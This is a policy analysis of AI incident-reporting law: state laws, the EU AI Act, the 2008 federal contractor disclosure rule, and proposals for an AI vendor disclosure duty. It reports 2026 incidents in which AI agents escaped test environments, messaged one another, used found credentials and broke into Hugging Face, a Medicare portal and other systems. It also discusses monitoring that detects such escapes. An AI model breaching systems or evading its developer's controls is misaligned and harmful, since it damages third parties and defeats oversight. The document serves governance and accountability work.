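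SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. A duty to report the same incident to a federal agency would not create a conflict, since a developer can file two reports, but a classified contract that forbade the developer to discuss the incident might create one.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. General-purpose models are those that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that one has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

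Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death can meet the definition, as can serious property damage far below $1 billion. But the definition requires a harmful result, so it does not cover an agent that deceives its developer without causing damage.

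Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) regards this as a gap because nobody can say when a provider is late. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers may sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for its signatories. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights, so a signatory may have to report a theft that California law would not require it to report.

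The code also defines near misses, but a provider needs to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Schwab and colleagues point out that a near miss would reach the AI Office most quickly through an update to the provider's safety framework or its report on the model, and the provider decides whether to make that update.

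Article 73 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, lets some providers report these incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

The table compares the three state laws with the EU's duty for general-purpose models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act |
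|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Nearly the same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Reportable incident | Harm from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Nearly the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
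| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
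| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public records law | Reports exempt from public records law | Annual public summary omits trade secrets and security details | Officials must protect confidential information and trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
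| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle safety risks; anonymous channel at large developers | No section on whistleblowers | Protection for employees who raise safety concerns | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The New York penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to governments. The state penalties are small relative to the developers' revenue. A developer that barely qualifies as large would owe at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for one violation in California. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's.

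The penalty section of California's SB 53 also covers only large frontier developers. A start-up that used investors' money to train a 10²⁶-operation model would have to report a critical safety incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Breaches of a developer's own framework

California requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes and can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The same fine applies to a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. New York imposes the same duty to comply and the same ban on false statements. These provisions make a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, at least while they remain in its framework. The developer may amend the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within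 30 days.

Neither state requires a developer to report its own violations of the law. A company that releases a model without running a test promised in its framework has violated the law, but it doesn't have to report this because a missing test is not a critical safety incident.

Outsiders might still find out that a developer skipped a test described in its framework. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A truthful summary would not include the skipped test, so a careful reader could find the omission by comparing the summary with the framework. Claiming that the test took place would be a further violation. But the developer writes both documents and may redact trade secrets and security details, and if the framework describes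 its tests in general terms, readers may not notice that one is missing. New York's law may make omissions easier to spot because it requires frameworks to explain the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks.

An employee could also report the breach. SB 53 protects staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, and breaking the framework is a violation. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects others who report violations. Large developers must also let the protected staff report anonymously inside the company, update them every month and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. An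 employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees but, unlike a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, receives no share of any fine.

SB 53's employee protections have their own, slightly broader list of incidents. The theft of weights counts there if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The broader list helps determine which employees the law protects but does not widen what the company must report.

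SB 53 gives a developer that discovers its own violation little reason to disclose it. It bases the fine on the severity of the violation, and does not mention any credit for disclosure or add a penalty for concealment. The 2008 rule penalizes both the violation and its concealment.

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. An auditor with access to testing records could discover a skipped test that no employee had reported. New York's legislators considered third-party audits but dropped them.

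In the EU, the AI Office can fine a provider for failing to assess and reduce systemic risk or for giving the office misleading information. A company that breaks its own framework does not commit a separate offense, though the breach could be evidence of an inadequate safety process. The duty to report still arises only when there is a serious incident.

### Reports so far and federal override

California has an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports in confidence, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries, normally quarterly, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous unreleased model before any incident occurs.

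The page does not publish the number of submissions. The first official count should appear in an anonymized, aggregated report that the Office of Emergency Services must produce each year from January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to omit most details to avoid identifying the company involved. A count of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the definition excludes many serious events. Enforcement will be easier to follow, since California's attorney general must bring a civil lawsuit to collect a fine.

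California may revise the thresholds. By January 2027 and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and it has been collecting public comments. Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to include a way to update such thresholds as the technology changes. The department is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which has more effect on which incidents the state learns about.

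The federal government could change the state requirements more quickly. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. The Pentagon reporting program in the House defense bill is not a substitute for the state laws, because it concerns AI systems within the Department of Defense.

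According to MultiState, OpenAI supports using the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A federal law modelled on them would give developers one set of rules, but it could also set a narrow definition of an incident for the whole country.

### Incident reporting in other countries

Few other governments require as much. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that don't host a leading developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States or China. Of the 105 entries on serious incident reporting in their dataset, 78 record the absence of a rule, though one jurisdiction can account for several entries. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, but two of those, France and Germany, are subject to the EU's.

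The study is a working paper, and its counts depend on how the researchers divided laws and guidance into separate provisions. Its main conclusion rests on a simpler test, which treats a duty as enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody files it. Only three of the 27 existing provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Two are in the EU AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule for generative AI in the courts. The researchers found no binding duty in force outside the EU that required an AI provider to report serious incidents.

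The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a largely Chinese team, similarly finds that fewer than 30 percent of a different sample of 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Some governments add AI to existing reporting systems. South Korea's financial regulator asks firms to report immediately if an AI incident threatens, or might threaten, the wider financial system. This covers near misses more directly than the EU's code does, but the guidance is voluntary. India uses its cyber incident reporting channel, which has a six-hour deadline. These systems usually keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that exposes no personal data and interrupts no service may not be reportable, however dangerous it was. India's planned national database of AI incidents would carry no penalties,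 to encourage organizations to report.

Japan's approach is the closest to a duty on government vendors. Its rules on government purchases of generative AI place separate reporting duties on the agency and its supplier. Neither duty has a fixed deadline or a stated penalty, so a supplier that conceals an incident risks little beyond its relationship with the agency.

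## Whether the 2008 rule would have caught the AI incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organizations' computers or used government websites in ways their developers had not intended. The 2008 rule was in force and both companies sell to federal agencies, but the rule probably did not require either company to report any of these incidents, because the agents do not appear to have been working on a federal contract and nobody has shown that a person committed one of the offenses on the rule's list.

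### Which AI deals carry the clause

DefenseScoop reported that the $200 million Pentagon award went to OpenAI's government business, OpenAI Public Sector, with the work due to finish in July 2026. Because the award is an other transaction agreement, it would contain the disclosure clause only if the negotiators had added it. If the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI took the same form, none of the four companies had the disclosure duty automatically. OpenAI also had less at stake than $200 million, since the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1 percent of the maximum (Breaking Defense, 2025). If the Pentagon later bought a finished product under an ordinary contract of that size, the contract would normally include the clause.

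Three of GSA's nominal-price AI deals, which were too small to carry the clause, were due to expire at the end of September 2026. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new agreement charges agencies for what they use, which could take it past the $7.5 million threshold. If 50,000 federal employees each used $15 worth of the service a month, their agencies would spend $9 million a year. The value of a supply schedule is the expected total of all orders, so the clause belongs in the contract if GSA expects that much use. But GSA has to make the estimate at award, before anyone knows how heavily agencies will use the product. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that Anthropic has also expanded its government business through a new GSA agreement, despite the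 Pentagon's blacklist. The same kind of estimate would determine whether that agreement carries the clause.

Agencies also buy models through resellers and cloud companies, whose contracts are often large enough to require the disclosure clause. The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines a subcontractor as any supplier, distributor, vendor or firm that furnishes supplies or services to or for a prime contractor. Read literally, this definition includes a developer whose model a reseller sells to an agency. On that reading, the reseller must put the clause in the developer's subcontract if the developer's share is large enough, and must itself disclose credible evidence that the developer committed a listed violation in connection with the contract. A developer could argue that it is not a subcontractor because it sells the reseller the same license as everyone else. Even if the developer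 lost that argument, the reseller would probably learn about an accident in the developer's laboratory from news reports.

The debarment ground covers FAR contracts of any size, so both companies probably had at least one contract subject to some part of the rule. Whether the rule would have covered the incidents depends on the other tests.

### Four incidents

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Warning signs had appeared earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.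 On July 5, after heavy agent traffic knocked out the server, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the people leading the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the messages meant. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests.

The main break-in at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 19 OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity, and the next day its investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on July 21. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI went public eight days after the main break-in ended and one day after it made the connection.

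The Australian incident happened first but came to light later, because OpenAI found it while reviewing past tests after the Hugging Face break-in. Early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released on November 23, dates the next steps as follows:

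- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- On September 11, about 36 hours later, agency staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On September 15, the agency confirmed the weakness, rated the impact low and took the portal offline.
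- On September 19, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

The agency heard from OpenAI 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

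On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had entered the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The first break-in was in April, at least three months earlier. Whether Anthropic was slow to disclose depends on when its staff first recognized what the models had done. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that it had also searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

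OpenAI then announced on September 25 that its review had found its agents accessing public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and public Census Bureau data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that one agent had used login details it found online to get the Census data and that others had posted SEC data on an online forum. OpenAI said it had notified the agencies in recent weeks and that none of the events was a breach.

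Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found in its own investigation that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found agents probing the Justice Department, the Navy and several state governments, but could not clearly link all of this activity to OpenAI.

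OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations by then, and the total later passed 100. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, its criteria for notification cover models that may have bypassed security controls or made an online service less available, and misaligned behavior that harmed someone else's website. None of these criteria requires a crime, so OpenAI was voluntarily reporting more than the 2008 rule would have required.

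The table applies the remaining tests to each incident.

| Test | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three organizations | US government sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a federal contract | None apparent; the agents were in an internal test | None; the portal belongs to Australia | None apparent; the models were in evaluations | Weak; agencies may be customers, but the agents were not working for them |
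| Listed violation | Arguable, if hacking counts as fraud | Arguable on the same basis | Arguable on the same basis | Weaker, because most of the activity involved public information |
| Human wrongdoer | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Company's knowledge of the event | July 20, with warning signs from late May | By August 12 | By July 30 at the latest | By September |

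### The link to a federal contract

The Medicare break-in does not meet the rule's requirement for a link to a federal contract, because the portal belongs to a foreign government. An agent that broke into a federal health database during the same kind of test would probably not meet it either, because an agency's ownership of the damaged computer does not link the break-in to one of its contracts.

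The Hugging Face break-in is a slightly harder case because OpenAI later sold GPT-5.6 models to the government. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data, although a different, internal model drove most of the break-in. On August 4, weeks later, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could now use the GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise. An agency lawyer could argue that the tests were part of preparing a product for the government, because OpenAI ran them partly to decide which safeguards the models needed before release. But the tests served every customer, and the break-in happened before agencies could use the models. Treating such tests as "performance" of a contract would connect almost everything in a developer's laboratory to its federal business.

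The SEC and the Commerce Department might well buy ChatGPT through GSA's agreement, but the agents that visited their websites were doing research tasks in training or evaluation, not filling an order from either agency. If an SEC employee had asked ChatGPT to collect some figures and the agent had used a stolen login to get them, the connection to the contract would be clear, but the incident would still lack a human offender and a violation listed in the rule.

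A developer's corporate structure could also put an incident outside the clause, which covers violations by a principal, employee, agent or subcontractor "of the Contractor". If OpenAI Public Sector signed an ordinary contract while the researchers worked for a different company in the group, the researchers would not be the contractor's employees. An agency could ask the parent company to sign instead, or write the clause to cover affiliates.

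### Why an AI agent is not an "agent"

The rule applies when a principal, employee, agent or subcontractor has committed the violation. An AI agent probably does not count as an "agent", which the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines as "any individual" with authority to act for the organization, such as a director, officer, employee or outside contractor. Federal law normally uses "individual" for a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an inventor because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an individual. That decision does not control the meaning of a purchasing clause, but a tribunal would need a good reason to read "individual" more broadly in a rule under which a company can lose its federal business.

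The definition also requires authority. OpenAI had told its agents to solve test problems and had tried to keep them off the internet, so even a human assistant who did the same would have exceeded his instructions. An AI system is not a subcontractor either, because it is not a supplier, distributor, vendor or firm.

The law can still treat an AI agent as a tool and look for the person who used it. Suppose a contractor's sales manager tells an agent to break into an agency's computers and copy a competitor's bid. The manager has probably committed a crime in connection with the award of a contract, and the company must disclose the crime once it has credible evidence. The 2008 rule covers this case without any change, but it doesn't cover the incidents of 2026, in which the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", as OpenAI wrote of the Hugging Face incident.

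Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Even if he is right, the rule does not require contractors to disclose reckless management of a laboratory. The False Claims Act covers reckless disregard for whether a claim for payment is true, but not for whether a test environment is secure.

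### Computer intrusion and intent

Hacking might fall under the disclosure clause, which covers Title 18 crimes "involving fraud". The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is in Title 18's chapter on fraud and false statements, in a section headed "Fraud and related activity in connection with computers". A cautious contractor could reasonably conclude that the clause covered an employee's hacking.

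The opposite reading is at least as good. Only some of the Act's offenses require an intent to defraud, and someone who reads a stranger's files without permission has not necessarily deceived anyone or gained anything of value. The councils also adopted the short list of crimes in 2008 because commenters feared having to report offenses unrelated to cheating the government.

Intent is a bigger obstacle for the AI incidents. The closest hacking offenses require a person to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or to have knowingly sent harmful code with the intent to cause damage. Title 18 also punishes anyone who willfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if he did it himself. Prosecutors could use these provisions against an engineer who ordered an agent to attack a company, but an engineer who leaves a gap in a test environment does not intend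 the access or the damage.

An engineer might also notice an agent inside someone else's server and leave it running to see what it does next. Prosecutors could argue that from then on he intends the access. His lawyer would answer that he did not start the intrusion and that failing to stop it is different from committing it. The team that saw OpenAI's agents on the internet in late May was not in this position, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened more than a month later.

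The agents' written reasoning shows the gap in the law. During the attack, one of them wrote that it was targeting an outside company with a leaked access key and that this was "arguably unauthorized". That would be strong evidence of intent if a human employee had written it and carried on, but because a model wrote it, it proves nothing about any person's state of mind unless someone at the company read it in time to act.

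Most of the activity on American government sites is less of a legal concern, since reading public pages is lawful. Using someone else's login to reach the Census data is more troubling because the agent had no permission to use the account, even though the data were public. The attempt to hack the Education Department's website failed, but attempted hacking is also a crime when a person intends it.

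### What managers knew

Under the 2008 rule, a contractor's duty to disclose begins when it has credible evidence of a violation, so knowing about an intrusion is not enough. The dates when the developers learned of the incidents still help show how the rule's timing would work for AI if the other tests could be met.

In the Hugging Face case, the leaders responding to the July 5 incident did not understand what the internal team had seen in May, so OpenAI's principals may not have had the knowledge that the debarment ground requires. An agency might still argue that the company itself had some of the evidence in May, which could be enough under paragraph (b) of the clause. At most, the May evidence concerned a breach of OpenAI's own controls, not an attack on another company. OpenAI made its role public a day after it connected the agents to the break-in, which would be timely on almost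 any reading.

OpenAI would have more trouble defending the four weeks it took to email Services Australia after its security team recorded the Medicare breach. Kwon told the hearing that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Under the 2008 rule, a contractor is expected to make an initial disclosure before the full investigation ends. The delay was also nearly twice the 15 days that California allows for a reportable incident. Kwon conceded that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". KBC reports that after OpenAI changed its practice, it alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours.

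Kwon's second reason for the poor handling was that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Similarly, OpenAI first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to forbidden strategies on hard tasks, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Under a violation-based duty, someone has to ask whether an event might be a crime. Security engineers are unlikely to ask that about a program that misbehaved in a test, so the company's lawyers might never learn of it.

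A company can also avoid having credible evidence of an incident by not looking for it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through billions of test and training runs. The review later grew to about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The disclosure clause requires due diligence to detect criminal conduct, so it would not require a developer to search old logs for accidents that were not crimes.

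Better monitoring would make it harder for a developer to say that it did not know. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The company designed the system with that incident in mind, so the replay is an easy test. A real escape in September is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

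### Breaches of a safety framework

A framework breach is in some ways closer than an AI agent's escape to the misconduct the 2008 rule was written for. When a developer skips a promised test, a manager has usually decided to skip it, knowing the company promised to run it, whereas an escape may involve no human decision to report. But a broken promise to the public is not a federal crime, and the rule does not cover violations of state law, such as California's ban on breaking a published framework.

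On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how it will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Information Age reported that OpenAI would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The Medicare email went out six days before the framework appeared, so the delay did not breach the framework. If OpenAI missed one of these deadlines today, it would break its own commitment, but the 2008 rule would not require it to tell an inspector general. A breach would also be hard to prove, because OpenAI decides when an incident is "ready for disclosure".

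A developer's breach of its own safety framework also has no link to a contract unless the framework has some role in the sale. GSA's clause does not require vendors to follow their frameworks, and an agency that has never asked about a developer's testing has not paid for it. If the developer includes its safety commitments in what it tells the agency, breaking them may lead to a false claim.

### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

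Under the False Claims Act, a request for federal money can be false because the request itself contains a lie or because a false statement helped the company get paid. The falsehood must be knowing, and it must be material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay.

Leaving out a violation can also be fraud. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a mental health clinic had billed Medicaid for counseling under codes that implied qualified staff, although many of its counselors lacked the required licenses. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific claims about a service but omits a violation of a material requirement, which makes those claims misleading half-truths. The Court also made materiality hard to prove. If the government keeps paying when it knows about the violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was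 not material.

Suppose an AI developer called Tarnfield sells an agency a model under a three-year, $12 million contract that is billed at $1 million a quarter and contains the disclosure clause. Tarnfield's framework, posted on its website, promises to test every major model for cyberattack skills before release.

If the agency never asked about testing and the contract does not mention the framework, a skipped test probably creates no false claim. Tarnfield invoices the agency for access to a model, and the agency has that access. The company has broken a promise to the public but has nothing to disclose under the 2008 rule.

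Now suppose the agency asked bidders how they test their models and used the answers to choose the winner. Tarnfield's sales director wrote that the company tested every major model, although she knew the latest one had shipped untested. The agency can argue that it would not have signed without the false answer, and courts can treat every invoice under a contract won by fraud as a false claim. Once Tarnfield's compliance staff find the release records and her emails, the company has credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation connected with the award, and it must write to the inspector general whether or not the model caused harm. Defense contractors have already lost money under the same reasoning over false cybersecurity scores.

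The case is harder if the director's answer was true when he or she gave it. Suppose the contract requires Tarnfield to follow its framework, and in the second year a manager skips a test to meet a release date while the finance office sends its usual invoice. Whether the invoice is false may depend on how it describes the service, whether the people who knew about the skipped test also knew that Tarnfield was billing for the model, and whether the agency cared. An agency that has built its work around the model might learn of the breach and keep paying, which would give Tarnfield a good defense.

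A framework's promise to carry out "appropriate" testing is also hard to prove false, and a developer can rewrite its framework. If Tarnfield had told the agency only that it followed its current framework, it could have removed the cyberattack test the day before releasing the model, and its statement would still have been true. Agencies that want a promise they can enforce would have to name the test in the contract or attach a dated copy of the framework.

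How much the government could recover also depends on the contract price. If Tarnfield won the contract by lying and the agency had paid four invoices, the government could claim that it lost the whole $4 million and seek triple that. Tarnfield would answer that the agency received a working model and lost little or nothing. Under a one-dollar deal like those of 2025, triple damages would be $3, so the government would recover little beyond the penalties for each false claim. It could recover more under OpenAI's new agreement, which charges for use.

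A lie about an incident could trigger the rule even when the incident itself does not. Suppose an agency had asked OpenAI in August whether any of the GPT-5.6 models the agency was about to use had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. A knowingly false denial could have been a crime under the federal false statements law, which is in the same chapter of Title 18 as the hacking law. The denial would also have been connected to a contract and made by a person. But OpenAI had little to hide, because it had already disclosed in July that two of its most capable models were responsible.

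Unlike the 2008 rule, the False Claims Act applies to requests for federal money under any type of agreement. A developer that lied about its safety tests to win a Pentagon prototype agreement could therefore owe triple damages, even though it had not been required to report the lie.

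## How a disclosure duty for AI vendors could be written

A disclosure duty for AI vendors could borrow most of its provisions from rules already in force. The mandatory disclosure rule has the strongest penalty for failing to disclose, the Pentagon's cyber clause has a fixed reporting deadline, and California's SB 53 has definitions written for AI accidents. GSA's AI clause shows how much the government has so far been willing to require of AI vendors.

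| | 2008 rule | Pentagon's cyber clause | GSA's AI clause | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of fraud, bribery or another listed violation | Cyber incident that affects defense information, its systems or critical support | Incident that may affect government data; material violation of the clause | Critical safety incident, usually with actual harm |
| Link to a contract | The company's own government contracts | Data, systems or support under the contract | A model that an agency buys | None |
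| Whose knowledge | The company's; a principal's for debarment | The contractor's "discovery", undefined | Actual knowledge for violations; discovery for incidents | The developer's discovery |
| Deadline | "Timely" | 72 hours | 72 hours, with daily updates on incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Recipient | Inspector general, with a copy to the contracting officer | Cyber Crime Center | Contracting officer | Office of Emergency Services |
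| Sanction | Suspension or debarment | Ordinary contract remedies | Suspension of use; capped removal costs | Fine of up to $1 million for large developers |

Two published texts come close to this duty, but neither makes a knowing failure to report a ground for debarment. GSA's clause requires vendors to report their own material violations, and section 1501 of the House defense bill would provide for collecting reports of AI incidents and near misses for the Pentagon.

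### What vendors would report

A list of violations is the fairest trigger for a severe penalty. Courts have long experience with fraud and bribery, a company can ask its lawyer whether an act qualifies, and no company loses federal business because of bad luck. But a list like the one in the 2008 rule probably would not have covered any of the AI incidents of 2026.

A duty to report defined events would cover accidents, if the definition is neither too narrow nor too broad. SB 53 mostly limits reporting to cases of death, injury or catastrophe, while the House bill counts any unintended operational harm, however small. A broad definition could produce many reports. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. They also cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues,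 which found that neither law provides for combining related incidents that are individually too small to report, or for escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible.

A workable definition would rely on facts that a security engineer can establish without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Four events would cover most of the ground:

- An AI system enters someone else's computers without permission.
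- An AI system disables or deceives its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.
- An AI system causes death, serious injury or more than $1 million in property damage, counting related events together.
- Someone copies a model's weights without permission.

The last event needs no proof of harm because a developer cannot recall stolen weights. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and Anthropic its three intrusions. An agent that used someone else's login to reach Census data would count, but one that read public pages on the SEC's website would not. The failed attempt on the Education Department's website would fall outside the duty as a near miss.

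The definition should cover only incidents that occur while the developer is training, testing or using the system, or while an agency is using it. Otherwise, any criminal who used a public chatbot to break into a company could trigger a federal report. This limit excludes serious misuse by private customers, which SB 53 covers only at a very large scale.

Framework breaches are harder to include because frameworks can be vague and developers can rewrite them. The argument for including them is that reporting a skipped test can warn the government before anything has gone wrong, and that someone usually chose to skip the test. The duty should therefore cover a short list of tests and safeguards attached to the contract, with dates and model names. An agency that wants a test for cyberattack skills can add it to the list, and both sides will know whether the developer ran it.

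### The link to federal business

The 2008 rule limited disclosure to a company's own government contracts, and there is a good argument for limiting an AI rule the same way. As a customer, the government has a legitimate interest in how the product it buys behaves, but no obvious claim to know what happens in the supplier's laboratory. Companies would also resent a purchasing rule that worked like a general safety law.

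That limit would exclude the incidents that matter most, because all the intrusions of 2026 took place in training or testing. Agencies' future models also come from developers' laboratories. If a laboratory's test environments leak, its next product may have learned behaviors there that no agency can see.

Debarment law offers a basis for extending the duty beyond a single contract. A debarring official considers whether the government can safely deal with the whole company, and the answer can depend on conduct unrelated to any one contract. The duty should therefore cover the developer and its affiliates, in testing as well as in use. It should also apply regardless of the contract's price, because a one-dollar deal can give thousands of federal employees access to a model. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is a better way to exclude small suppliers, though it is only a rough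 measure of danger.

Resellers may learn of an incident only if the model's developer tells them, so they should have to pass the duty to the developer, which would report directly to the government, as subcontractors do under both the 2008 rule and the cyber clause. If a large developer refuses the terms, the reseller can't sell that model to agencies, so GSA would do better to negotiate the terms once with each developer.

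Other transaction agreements and similar agreements outside the FAR would need their own instruction. For example, when GSA issued a class deviation in 2026 on another clause, 52.222-90, it used a separate acquisition letter to cover leases, concessions and other agreements outside the FAR. Under the same deviation, contracting officers are to expect contractors to report "potential violations" of that clause, a lower threshold than credible evidence.

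### Knowledge and deadlines

The people who led OpenAI's response to the July 5 incident did not understand what colleagues had seen in May. If only a principal's knowledge started the deadline, a company would gain time whenever its staff failed to pass on a warning. But a company might breach its contract because a junior engineer misread a log if any employee's knowledge counted.

The clause could start the deadline when an employee responsible for security, safety or monitoring reasonably believes that an event occurred. Debarment would still require that a principal knowingly failed to disclose the event, as under the 2008 rule.

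A monitoring system can flag an escape in an alert that nobody reads, which makes it harder to decide whether the developer knew. A company should not benefit from leaving alerts unread, so the clause could treat the developer as knowing about an event five days after a specific alert about it. Developers would reasonably object that they receive many false alarms and cannot review them all in time. The rule should therefore apply only where the alert was correct and identified the event, not where an investigator later found a clue among thousands of routine messages.

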